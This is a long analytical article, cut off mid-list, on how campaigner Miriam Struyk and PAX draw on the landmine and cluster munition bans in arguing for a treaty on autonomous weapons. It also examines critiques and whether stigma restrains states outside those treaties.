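# Miriam Struyk on what the landmine and cluster munition bans teach the campaign against killer robots

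## Struyk, PAX and the two treaties she draws on

Miriam Struyk is a Dutch peace campaigner who worked on the international ban on cluster munitions and then helped start the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign is a coalition of citizens' groups that wants a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots" when they operate without meaningful human control, the campaign's standard for how much human judgement must remain over whom or what a weapon attacks. There is still disagreement about exactly what that standard requires.

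Struyk bases part of her case on two earlier treaties, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. Struyk and Ekelhof (2013), in *Robotisering van het leger een reëel gevaar* ("Robotisation of the army a real danger"), cite both as cases in which citizens' groups and states worked together to prevent further suffering from existing weapons. Merel Ekelhof was a law student and an intern at Struyk's organisation. Six months later, Struyk appealed to human dignity in a speech to diplomats in Geneva and mentioned neither treaty (*Side event Killer Robots at CCW, May 15 2014*, Struyk, 2014).

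Struyk began as a peace activist during the war in Bosnia, according to the Future of Life Institute's *UN Treaty on Nuclear Weapons*, a 2017 podcast on which she was a guest. In 1996 she joined the organisation that is now PAX, and her first posting was to the Balkans. According to PAX's *Organization*, PAX was formed by the merger of Pax Christi Netherlands and the Interkerkelijk Vredesberaad, an interchurch peace council. It was called IKV Pax Christi until around the start of 2014. Back in the Netherlands, Struyk ran PAX's lobbying, then set up its humanitarian disarmament department and led it for about ten years. Humanitarian disarmament restricts weapons because of the harm they do to people, not to balance power between states. She also developed campaigns to stop banks and other investors from financing the makers of cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. By November 2013 she was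 on the board of the killer robots campaign, and by 2017 she was PAX's director of programmes.

When PAX announced that appointment, it credited her with a leading role in creating the Convention on Cluster Munitions. This is an employer's praise for a new director, but PAX's part in the convention is not in doubt. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Susi Snyder* (2022), Snyder, who ran PAX's work on nuclear weapons, described PAX as "heavily involved" in the campaign against cluster munitions and "somewhat involved" in the one against landmines. Struyk therefore seems to know the cluster munition ban from working on it, and the landmine ban more through the people who made it.

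### The CCW and its consensus rule

Both bans came about because the same forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), had failed to produce them. The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty whose parties meet in Geneva and add protocols on particular weapons. It is part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

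The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, which a UN legal opinion quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". In practice, one state can block a proposal that every other state supports, so those who want a strong rule have to weaken it until no government objects. Human Rights Watch wrote its history of the two bans to persuade governments to negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

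The CCW's parties have reached consensus on a ban before. At their first review conference, in October 1995, they adopted a protocol that prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Such lasers were in development, but no army had yet used them widely. Struyk and Ekelhof credit pressure from civil society for the protocol and count it among the few cases in which governments acted in time. *Precedent for Preemption*, a Human Rights Watch memorandum to CCW delegates, presents the protocol as a model for a ban on killer robots. The protocol is narrower than the two later treaties because it does not forbid states to develop, make or store the lasers.

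### The Ottawa process, 1996–97

The same review conference continued into 1996 and did much less about antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. Their toll in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia had become widely known. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of citizens' groups, had been the first to treat the mines as a humanitarian problem and to call for an international ban. By the time of the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross, two UN agencies and the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, were also calling for one. The CCW parties could agree only on an amended protocol that still allowed armies to use the mines. It required, among other things, that mines be detectable and that some destroy themselves after a time.

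Governments that wanted more then left the forum. Seventy-five states, by Human Rights Watch's count, met in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. To attend, they had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban. On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, challenged them to come back at the end of 1997 and sign a treaty.

That left 14 months. Canada led the work with a core group of like-minded states, which shared an aim and agreed to pursue it together without waiting for governments that opposed it. The group included Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands (Struyk's own country), Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Conferences followed in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels between February and June 1997. At Brussels the organisers again asked for a pledge. Only states that signed a declaration promising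 to negotiate a treaty by the end of the year could take full part in the final talks. Other states could attend as observers, as could UN agencies, the Red Cross and the landmine campaign.

The final talks ran in Oslo from 1 to 18 September 1997 and involved 120 states. A two-thirds majority could change the text on points of substance, under a rule the organisers took from the negotiation of the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, but nobody ever had to use it. The pledge had probably done more than the voting rule, because governments that rejected a ban outright had no say over the wording, and participants with doubts knew that holding out would not stop the rest.

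The United States pressed for a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. The landmine campaign successfully lobbied against all these demands and secured provisions on help for victims. Its members, including mine survivors and military veterans, worked both inside and outside the conference hall. One US negotiator, irritated that citizens' groups had nearly the same standing as governments, called the negotiations "a free for all". The Nobel committee awarded the 1997 Peace Prize to the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams.

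The conference adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September, and governments signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. Human Rights Watch counts 121 signatures. Mary Wareham, who worked for Williams at the time, gives the number as 122 in the Victoria University of Wellington's *The human stopping killer robots*. China, Russia and the United States did not sign and have not joined since. Campaigners still expected the treaty to affect such countries through stigma. Stigma here means the social and political consequences of making, using or financing a weapon widely seen as unacceptable, including for those not bound by any treaty.

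The treaty has been in force since 1 March 1999. Its members may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines under any circumstances, or help anyone else to do so. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land.

### The Oslo process, 2007–08

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters many small explosives over a wide area. Some fail to go off and lie in fields and streets, where they can kill people years later. The CCW parties first addressed this aftermath, with a 2003 protocol on clearing explosives left behind by a war, whatever weapon they came from. The protocol placed no limit on cluster munitions themselves.

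In the summer of 2006 Israel used cluster munitions on a large scale in Lebanon. *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the treaty from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, places a full chapter on Lebanon directly before the one on how the Oslo process began. The timing supports a link between the two, since the CCW held its third review conference only months after the war. A group of states had proposed talks on a cluster munitions protocol, but several others objected, which was enough to block the proposal under the consensus rule. On the last day Norway announced that it would start its own process.

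It took five conferences and 15 months:

| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | Oslo | 46 states set the goal of a ban by the end of 2008 |
| May 2007 | Lima | Discussion of what the treaty should contain |
| December 2007 | Vienna | Further discussion of the treaty's contents |
| February 2008 | Wellington | A declaration committing its supporters to negotiate from a draft text |
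| May 2008 | Dublin | 107 states adopt the convention |

Norway and its partners (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru) followed the Ottawa method closely. Only states that had endorsed the Wellington declaration could negotiate in Dublin, and a two-thirds majority could again decide matters of substance. The core group wrote a single text itself and revised it after each conference, whereas UN negotiators commonly leave rival wordings, including the weakest, in brackets and argue over them to the end. In Dublin the president could put the whole treaty to a vote, but the delegates adopted the convention by acclamation on 30 May 2008. China, Russia and the United States had again stayed away.

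Campaigners took part as the Cluster Munition Coalition. According to Human Rights Watch, they had almost the same standing as states, except that in the final negotiations they could not formally propose wording or take part in adopting the treaty. They gathered evidence of harm, analysed drafts and lobbied delegations in private. Dozens of survivors of cluster munitions or landmines participated as "ban advocates". The Red Cross circulated legal analyses of the text and recommended amendments, and the UN Development Programme helped run a Norwegian fund that supported poorer states in taking part. Countries that made or stored the weapons negotiated alongside countries such as Laos and Lebanon, whose land was heavily contaminated with cluster munition remnants.

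The convention prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land, and they must provide survivors with medical care and support. Article 2 excludes from the definition of a cluster munition any weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each one meets a minimum weight, can detect and engage a single target, and destroys or deactivates itself when it fails. This exception bears on the later debate because a sensor that picks out the target was, in 2008, part of what made a weapon acceptable.

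The convention also forbids members to assist anyone in a prohibited activity. Struyk drew on that clause in her campaign for disinvestment, the withdrawal of loans and investments from the companies that make a weapon.

Negotiating the treaty took only fifteen months, but in the newspaper article *Killer robots must remain science-fiction*, Struyk and PAX's general director, Gruiters, write that the wait for a ban on cluster bombs lasted decades.

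### From a report on drones to the London launch

PAX's work on autonomous weapons grew out of its work on drones. In May 2011 Struyk's colleagues Cor Oudes and Wim Zwijnenburg published *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?*, a report on unmanned systems in war that also covered weapons able to operate without a human controller. PAX's *Killer Robots* dates the organisation's first writing on the subject to that year. The Rathenau Institute, which advises the Dutch parliament on technology, was also urging the Netherlands to seek an international ban on autonomous armed robots.

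The campaign began at a meeting of citizens' groups in New York. *Killer Robots* (Struyk and Ekelhof, 2014) dates the meeting to October 2011, probably a slip for 2012. *Mary Wareham*, a Human Rights Watch staff profile, gives 2012 as the year the campaign began. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a report that brought the discussion much wider attention. Within weeks the US Defense Department issued a policy on autonomous weapons that called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and left their future development open.

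The coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. The campaign sought to end the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and argued that people must always keep meaningful control over the use of force. PAX calls itself a founder of the campaign in *Deadly Decisions* (Ekelhof and Struyk, 2014), and the contributor note to the February 2014 article describes Struyk herself as a co-founder.

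Many of her fellow campaigners had worked on the earlier bans. Wareham, the coordinator until 2021, had gone from the landmine campaign to work on the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36, who coined the phrase "meaningful human control", also influenced the development of that convention, according to the Future of Life Institute. Jody Williams spoke against the new weapons at a parliamentary briefing in London the month the campaign began. Their experience gave them good reason to see killer robots as the next weapon to ban.

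Their first diplomatic success, however, came in the CCW, the forum that the earlier campaigns had left. In November 2013 its parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which also works by consensus.

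## What Struyk takes from the earlier bans, and whether killer robots are too different

Struyk's fullest appeal to the earlier bans is a single paragraph near the end of the article she and Ekelhof published in November 2013. Over the next four years she discussed killer robots in a speech, a podcast and a panel discussion, but did not set out the lessons of the two treaties at length in any of them. Together, her remarks form only the outline of an argument, and parts of it are in tension with each other.

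### From blinding lasers to human dignity

Struyk and Ekelhof use the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers to show that governments can ban a weapon before anyone has developed it, and the later landmine and cluster munition treaties as examples of citizens' groups and states acting together. The campaign needed both precedents because it wanted a movement like the one against landmines to oppose a weapon that, they thought, most probably did not exist yet.

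Timing was the more pressing issue. Frans Timmermans, then the Dutch foreign minister, had told a newspaper that armies always get new weapons first and the rules come later. Struyk and Ekelhof agreed that this had already happened with drones, but thought there was still time to prevent it with killer robots.

The laser protocol owes less to civil society than they suggest. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, trace it to Sweden and Switzerland, which decided in 1986 to pursue a ban, and to the Red Cross. The Red Cross took up the issue in 1989 and held four expert meetings by 1991. It relied on expertise to persuade governments and did not shame them publicly. Citizens' groups also backed the ban, but their campaign was looser than the later one against landmines. These groups included Pax Christi International, the movement behind one of PAX's two parent organisations.

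The claim that killer robots are still undeveloped is also doubtful. Struyk and Ekelhof classed Israel's Iron Dome and the Dutch-designed Goalkeeper, which both shoot down incoming missiles, as merely automatic. Such systems perform a fixed task in a limited space, and a person can still intervene. Rosert and Sauer, however, count at least one weapon already in service as fully autonomous: the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it finds a target. By their definition, it is too late to ban the whole class in advance, but a treaty could still stop many of the weapons that might follow.

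In 2014 Struyk's argument no longer drew on the earlier bans. According to PAX's *Stop killer robots while we still can*, the organisation was to present *Deadly Decisions* at the campaign's annual conference in London on 26 February. In that report Ekelhof and Struyk mention neither the lasers nor the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Their only comparison is with nuclear weapons, and it is discouraging. They write that governments became open to a treaty only after several of them had the weapons, and that those that had them mainly wanted to stop others from getting them.

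At a side event during the CCW's first expert meeting on the subject, Struyk (2014), in *Side event Killer Robots at CCW*, went through the report's eight objections:

- Killing by machine is unethical in itself.
- The weapons would make it easier to go to war.
- They could not tell civilians from fighters.
- They could not weigh civilian harm against military gain.
- It would be unclear who should answer for unlawful deaths.
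- Governments could use them in secret.
- They would terrify local people and provoke retaliation.
- They would be cheap to copy, and so would spread, including to armed groups.

Most of the speech was about the ethical objection. Struyk did not believe killer robots could ever obey international humanitarian law, but she said even if they could, "we should not allow these machines to be developed, let alone deployed". She argued that a machine cannot make the moral choice a soldier can make to refuse an order to fire on his own people. She also thought it demeaned everyone to know they might become "collateral damage in the calculations of a machine".

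### The building blocks of a treaty

Struyk drew on the earlier campaigns again in July 2017, on a podcast with Richard Moyes. "We know from other treaties that you need these kind of building blocks," she said in the edited version, the Future of Life Institute's *Banning Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons with Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk* (2017). In the institute's full recording, she listed the building blocks as an international coalition, bodies such as the Red Cross, a few governments that want to take the issue forward, and active citizens and academics. By her count, 19 states had called for a ban and more than 70 were discussing the weapons in the CCW. She admitted that the campaign did not yet have the governments it needed to lead the effort.

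The list describes campaigns that won, so it cannot show that another campaign with the same parts will win. It also doesn't address the problem of banning a weapon before it has done any harm. When the interviewer asked about precedents for that, it was Moyes who brought up blinding lasers.

When the interviewer suggested that autonomous weapons might spare civilians, Struyk replied that campaigners had had the same debate about earlier weapons. That technology had not lived up to its promises once armies used it, she said, though she gave no example. She also found the argument unfair, because it came mainly from states with advanced industries, which would probably use the weapons first. She suggested asking these states how they would feel if someone used such weapons against their own soldiers.

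She returned to this point in The Hague on 30 November 2017, at a panel discussion that the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator covered in *Autonome wapens* (2017). Leon Kester, who studied artificial intelligence at the research institute TNO, said that people would not lose moral control. Struyk replied that faith in technology had not always turned out well. She added that people must always be able to recall a weapon, and that PAX and other organisations were not convinced that autonomous weapons were inevitable. Armies had long regarded mines as indispensable, so the landmine ban would have been good evidence for her view, but the journal does not record that she mentioned it.

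### The differences she concedes

Struyk acknowledges that the comparison with earlier weapons has limits. In the podcast, she said she sometimes found it difficult to work on killer robots because, depending on how one defined them, they had not yet appeared on the battlefield. In other campaigns, she had visited places where armies had used the weapons, talked to the people affected and worked with survivors to get the weapons restricted or banned. Moyes agreed and pointed out that campaigners therefore lack evidence as well as motivation. This is a significant concession, because survivors and records of harm did much to persuade governments in the Ottawa and Oslo processes.

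She also told the Future of Life Institute that the issue was "not so much about a weapon system" as about how to control warfare. She said that autonomy is a continuum, and that the campaign wanted to make sure a human being still decides who is a legitimate target. She suggested that governments begin with the weapons they already have, explain why they think people have meaningful control over them, and then discuss where to draw the line, "be it by a legal treaty or in other ways". She thought human rights law would have to be considered too, since the police might also use such systems.

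Finally, she thought this campaign needed academics and people from companies more than other disarmament campaigns had. In her work on cluster munitions, companies had mostly been the targets of pressure.

### Rosert and Sauer's objection

The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer focused on these same differences in a critique published in May 2020. They want binding rules on autonomous weapons, and Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that sat with PAX on the campaign's steering committee. But they object that the campaign modelled itself on earlier successes even though weapon autonomy is a different kind of problem.

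They compare it with the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, using three groups of factors from research on how international norms arise. The first group concerns the issue, including how campaigners describe the weapon and connect it to rules that people already accept. The second concerns the actors whom campaigners mobilise, shame, lobby and ally with. The third concerns the institution, meaning the forum that campaigners choose or try to change. The last column shows the position in 2020.

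| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Permanent blindness, which anyone can imagine | Lost limbs, with hospital data and photographs | No pictures of victims, no typical injury |
| Legal principle | No unnecessary suffering | Distinction between civilians and fighters | Human control, not yet a binding principle |
| Object of the ban | A recognisable weapon | A recognisable weapon | A function that engineers can add to almost any weapon |
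| Campaign | Red Cross expertise, some citizens' groups | Over a thousand citizens' groups, public shaming | 160 citizens' groups in 66 countries, mostly online |
| Leading states | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
| Forum | CCW | CCW, then the Ottawa process | CCW |

Rosert and Sauer have few complaints about the actors. They think the campaign's coalition, expertise and lobbying resemble those of its predecessors and help its cause. These three strengths cover most of Struyk's building blocks. Rosert and Sauer also find that the campaign lacks a leading state, as Struyk had already said.

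They see the main weakness in how campaigners describe the issue. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also makes the weapons sound like science fiction, which lets opponents dismiss the talks as premature. Photographs of mine victims did not have this problem. A ban also works best when everyone can see which weapons it prohibits, but an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely operated one, and the same machine can be autonomous for one task and not for another.

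Rosert and Sauer also worry that the campaign's legal argument could become obsolete. Campaigners had argued that autonomous weapons would be unable to distinguish civilians from fighters, much as landmine campaigners had called mines indiscriminate. Unlike mines, however, autonomous weapons rely on software that improves, so they might one day comply with the law as well as remotely operated weapons do, or better.

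They did not make cluster munitions one of their main cases, although this is the ban Struyk knew best. It would have complicated their point about recognisable weapons, because the negotiators in Dublin had to define the category themselves, using technical features such as the number and weight of the submunitions. Most of the objection still stands, because an inspector can check those features by examining the weapon, while nobody can tell by looking at a drone whether a person will approve its targets.

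Rosert and Sauer recommend three changes:

- The campaign should argue mainly from human dignity, not from the machines' inability to tell civilians from fighters.
- It should ask for a positive obligation to keep weapons under human control, instead of a ban on a category of weapon.
- It should stay in the CCW and press for majority voting, which they say the convention allows.

They thought it was too early to leave the CCW when only 30 states supported a ban and none was leading the effort. They acknowledged that Norway had taken that risk over cluster munitions when only 25 states backed a declaration on them, but those states included several European middle powers, and support was growing.

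### How much of the critique applies to Struyk

Struyk had already put dignity first in both *Deadly Decisions* and the Geneva speech, six years before Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign to do so. Their description of the campaign fits her work less well than it fits the early publicity, especially *Losing Humanity*, which argued that killer robots could not comply with humanitarian law.

She had also been asking about human control from the start. In 2013 Struyk and Ekelhof wrote that an operator needs enough information to properly understand the target area and the likely effects of an attack. They argued that control had to mean more than pressing a button when a light comes on, and doubted that a few seconds to veto an attack would be enough. At the panel in The Hague, according to the Militaire Spectator, PAX sought a treaty that defines meaningful human control and sets out how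 to enforce it. PAX's *Policy brief autonome wapens* (2023) still calls for a treaty that guarantees such control.

But Ekelhof and Struyk had also demanded a comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using the weapons. A duty to keep control would also forbid anyone to use a weapon without that control, but the ban would apply to laboratories and factories as well. Rosert and Sauer note that by 2019 the campaign had begun to move towards a positive obligation.

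In their account of the laser talks, France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, whatever weapon caused it. Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the United States prevailed when the CCW adopted the narrower kind of rule in 1995. A duty of human control would also regulate a method of warfare rather than a particular device, so the laser talks are a warning about that route.

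The critique does count against Struyk on distinction. In *Deadly Decisions* she and Ekelhof wrote that machine intelligence "currently" made it impossible to apply the rule, and in a footnote they cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin's speculation that machines might match people at the task within 20 years. The speech three months later left out "currently". The 2013 article relies on the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who said that no robot could yet tell a person from a dog standing on its hind legs. Software now does that routinely. Ekelhof and Struyk's better argument was that telling a fighter from a civilian often depends on intentions and circumstances, as when an approaching soldier may be about to attack or surrender. Improved image recognition does not answer that argument, though they do not prove that machines will never make such judgments.

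Struyk could drop the point about distinction and keep her main argument, which rests on dignity, but the landmine and cluster munition treaties do little to support that argument. Campaigners won those treaties with evidence of what the weapons did to civilians. Campaigners can appeal to dignity against a weapon that has no victims to show, but the appeal gives governments nothing to count or photograph. Ekelhof and Struyk offer public revulsion as evidence instead. They cite a survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter in which most American respondents opposed killer robots, with the strongest disapproval among those with a military background. They connect this to the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war under which "the dictates of the public conscience" count even where no treaty applies. But opinion polls are weaker evidence than hospital records, and governments can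 more easily wait for public opinion to change.

Struyk could also have used the landmine ban to support the dignity argument, since a mine kills without anyone deciding, at that moment, who should die. She does not make this comparison in the article, the speech or the podcast.

### Osinga and civilian technology

Frans Osinga, an air commodore and professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, raised a different objection at the panel in The Hague. He said a ban was not an option because autonomous systems were developing rapidly in the civilian sector. He expected the technology to take another 20 to 30 years to mature. He accepted that the weapons might be destabilising and spread to armed groups, but thought politicians could perhaps make their responsible use possible.

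In 2013, Struyk and Ekelhof had started from the same fact, that small changes could make peaceful technology lethal, and had concluded that governments should act quickly. The laser protocol supports them against Osinga's flat conclusion. It banned one kind of laser weapon but left alone the many other uses of lasers, including measuring distances, guiding munitions and communicating.

Osinga's point is stronger as a warning about enforcement, and *Deadly Decisions* supports it. Ekelhof and Struyk observe that an autonomous system is not a weapon until someone arms it, so developers could hide their work until the final stage. They also repeat Sharkey's estimate that a crude version might cost as little as £250. Landmines are cheap too, but a government that gives them up can count and destroy its stocks, which it cannot do with software that also has civilian uses.

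Osinga also told the audience that commanders want to be in control, and that this slows the purchase of new technology. A rule on human control would therefore require something that, by his account, commanders already want.

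## Whether stigma restrains those who stay outside a treaty

Campaigners expect stigma to restrain even the countries outside the two treaties, such as China, Russia and the United States, and the companies based there. Struyk makes a version of this argument about money in the 2017 podcast, though she doesn't use the word "stigma" and speaks instead of a norm that grew among states and financial institutions. Moyes came closer to the general claim when he told the Future of Life Institute that the coming ban on nuclear weapons would change the legal and political background against which nuclear states defend their arsenals. Struyk said she very much agreed.

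### Article 1(1)(c) and the banks

PAX's disinvestment campaign relies on Article 1(1)(c) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, in which members promise never to "assist, encourage or induce anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. The article does not mention money, but Beenes and Uiterwaal (2018) argue in PAX's report *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions* that financing a manufacturer is a form of assistance, because manufacturers cannot produce weapons without capital. By their count, 35 states had said they read the article this way and another 11 had passed laws against such investments. Together these were fewer than half of the 120 states that had signed or joined the treaty.

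PAX and the Belgian group FairFin published their first list of investors in October 2009, and new editions followed almost every year. The researchers first look for companies that have made cluster munitions, or key components of them, since governments adopted the treaty in May 2008. A contract, a delivery or a line in a government budget counts as evidence. They then search for banks, insurers and pension funds that have lent to these companies, helped them issue shares or bonds, or hold their securities, and publish the names in a "Hall of Shame". Institutions that completely rule out such investments go into a "Hall of Fame". The weapons can be any share of a company's business, however small, because a company can move money between divisions.

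Struyk told the Future of Life Institute that the campaign had some success. She said it "saw the capital shrinking" and that a defence company eventually announced it would stop making cluster munitions because of trouble with its financiers.

She did not name the company, but the dates fit Textron, an American manufacturer. In August 2016 Textron told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it would stop producing its Sensor Fuzed Weapon, and it made its last delivery in the second quarter of 2017, shortly before the podcast came out. Orbital ATK, which had supplied the weapon's rocket motor, also left the business and said that cluster munitions had no place in a modern army's arsenal.

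Beenes and Uiterwaal attribute both decisions "at least partly" to pressure from the financial sector. But they quote Textron only on what it decided, not why, so they do not confirm the motive Struyk describes. They also mention the US government's suspension of cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia, which suggests another cause. The suspension came in May 2016, three months before Textron's announcement, after human rights groups had reported the use of American cluster bombs in Yemen. Saudi Arabia was one of the weapon's buyers, so the same bad publicity may have both lost Textron a customer and worried its investors. That would still count as stigma, but the disinvestment campaign would deserve only part of the credit.

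In 2018 Textron still had contracts to give the US government technical support for cluster munitions and to help the Indian Air Force with flight tests. Beenes and Uiterwaal regard this as assistance with stockpiling, which the treaty forbids its members to provide.

### Did the capital shrink?

Struyk's remark about shrinking capital is easier to check, because PAX publishes totals. The first two totals in the table appear in the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Stop funding cluster bomb producers* (2012) and *Over US$24 billion invested in cluster bomb producers worldwide* (2013). The third is from PAX's 2016 edition, and Beenes and Uiterwaal give the last two.

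| Edition | Institutions listed | Total invested |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 137 | over $43 billion |
| 2013 | 139 | over $24 billion |
| 2016 | 158 | $28 billion |
| 2017 | 166 | $31 billion |
| 2018 | 88 | $8.7 billion |

By the time Struyk spoke in late June 2017, total investment had fallen once and then risen by more than a quarter, while the number of institutions had gone up in every edition shown. The early fall is hard to interpret because the 2012 total covers investments since 2009 and the 2013 total only those since June 2010, so some older loans must have dropped out. Neither announcement lists the companies, and removing one or two large manufacturers could also have lowered the total.

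Of the 166 institutions on PAX's 2017 list, 104 were no longer on it in 2018. PAX had listed 63 of them for investments in Textron or Orbital ATK, which it no longer counted as producers. Another 26 had made loans or provided services before June 2015, when the new counting period began. The other 15 had holdings in Asian manufacturers, but those holdings had fallen below PAX's listing threshold of 0.1 per cent. So 89 of the 104 could have left the list without selling any shares or changing any policy.

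In an appendix, Beenes and Uiterwaal still list the investors in Textron and Orbital ATK, whose investments add up to about $39.9 billion. Including them would bring the 2018 total to $48.6 billion, far more than the year before. The comparison is rough, since share prices change and Northrop Grumman's takeover of Orbital ATK in June 2018 may have attracted short-term investors. Textron's own pension fund also accounts for almost $3 billion. But there is no sign in the appendix that investors were abandoning the two companies.

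PAX's totals therefore do not support Struyk's remark, apart from the ambiguous fall between 2012 and 2013. This damages her case less than it might seem, because the campaign wanted companies to stop making the weapons, and a company can do that without losing its investors.

The investors' home countries are better evidence that the treaty had an effect. In 2012, 27 of the 137 institutions came from countries that had signed or joined it, and in 2018 only seven of the 88 did. Counting the investors in Textron and Orbital ATK would add nine more, so the number did fall, but by less than these figures suggest. Over the same period, the number of countries with laws against such investments rose from five to 11. By 2018, 110 institutions, including HSBC, had policies against investing in cluster munitions, though Beenes and Uiterwaal found shortcomings in 62 of them.

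Much less changed outside the treaty. Chinese, South Korean and American institutions made up 74 of the 88 on the 2018 list, and only one of the 48 institutions in the Hall of Fame came from a country that had not joined. Banks can put pressure on a manufacturer such as Textron, which raises money on international markets. They have little influence over Norinco, a Chinese state-owned company on the same list. PAX also leaves out producers if it cannot trace who finances them.

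PAX has used the same method against nuclear weapons in its yearly report, *Don't Bank on the Bomb*. Struyk said in the podcast that PAX had found 319 financial institutions with more than half a trillion dollars invested in 27 companies between 2013 and 2016. She regretted that the draft nuclear ban did not explicitly forbid financing, but hoped that governments would again read a ban on assistance as covering it. She also valued disinvestment because ordinary people could take part by telling their bank not to use their money for these weapons.

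### How outsiders have behaved

The Cluster Munition Coalition published the *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* in September. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), it found no confirmed use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any country after that country joined the treaty. Members have destroyed 1.49 million of the weapons. This record is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them, because the countries that join a ban are often those that need the weapon least.

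Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, five countries outside the treaty used cluster munitions: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. That total is one of the highest the Monitor has recorded. The Monitor also found evidence of new production in nine countries.

The most important case for the stigma argument is the United States, which had seemed to respond to stigma in 2016 without joining the treaty. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the US Defense Department, five years after announcing that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the Monitor's findings, records two further changes. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first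 time against the yearly UN resolution that supports the treaty, and only Russia voted with it. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye. Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies would handle the transfer, although Bulgaria is a party to the treaty and has promised not to assist in such activities.

These events also show a limit to disinvestment, because a government that wants the weapons can pay for them itself even if banks refuse to lend to the manufacturer.

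However, 138 states supported the resolution in the same UN vote, including 25 that have not joined the treaty. Such a vote commits a state to little, but it suggests that many outsiders would rather not defend the weapon in public. The landmine ban may have had more influence. Bergstrom (2019), in *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty*, credits it with mostly ending the large-scale use of mines outside a few conflict zones, and thinks the two treaties together created "a powerful stigma".

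### The countries that left

Since Bergstrom wrote, some members have decided they want the weapons back. On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In December Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. They cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine tried to suspend its obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty for the duration of the war, which is unlawful according to Landmine Monitor (2025).

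These withdrawals are a bigger problem for the stigma argument than Russia's use of mines. The five governments had agreed that the weapon was unacceptable, and they care about their reputation among the allies who stayed in the treaty. They evidently thought they could withstand the disapproval. The argument still has some support, because the five left openly, through the procedure the treaty provides, and the other 161 of the 166 members did not join them. All five also border Russia, so they may be a poor guide to what members elsewhere will do.

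Tamar Gabelnick, the director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, was less reassured. She said that Lithuania's decision on cluster munitions had already affected the Mine Ban Treaty, and warned of a wider "domino effect" (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2025). If she is right, each departure makes the next less embarrassing, just as each new member once made staying outside more awkward.

Landmine casualties have also risen. The *Landmine Monitor 2026* counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the rise partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But most of the withdrawals came too late in the year to explain the figure. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) points mainly to the civil war in Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, and to Syria.

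### Can stigma attach to autonomy?

Landmines and cluster munitions had been killing and injuring people for decades when campaigners set out to stigmatise them. In *When stigmatization does not work*, the political scientists Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) doubt that the same strategy can succeed with autonomous weapons. They ask why the campaign had not won a treaty after ten years despite its wide support, though they do not dispute its ethical goals.

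Their answer is that the campaign and its allies have presented the weapons as a more urgent threat than an expert debate would justify, which they call "over-securitization". They describe two ways this happens. In "hybridization", scientists, companies, journalists and officials all join in, and the message becomes inconsistent. In "grafting", campaigners and the media connect the weapons to other fears, such as an uprising of intelligent machines or the robots in the *Terminator* films. Both can attract more supporters and alarm more people without bringing a treaty any closer.

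The evidence is a discourse analysis, a close comparison of selected statements and images from the campaign and those who support its cause. Solovyeva and Hynek found disagreement on three basic points:

- Some definitions cover only weapons that attack people, while others would include systems that shoot down missiles.
- PAX wrote that killer robots did not exist yet, but another campaigning website said they were already here.
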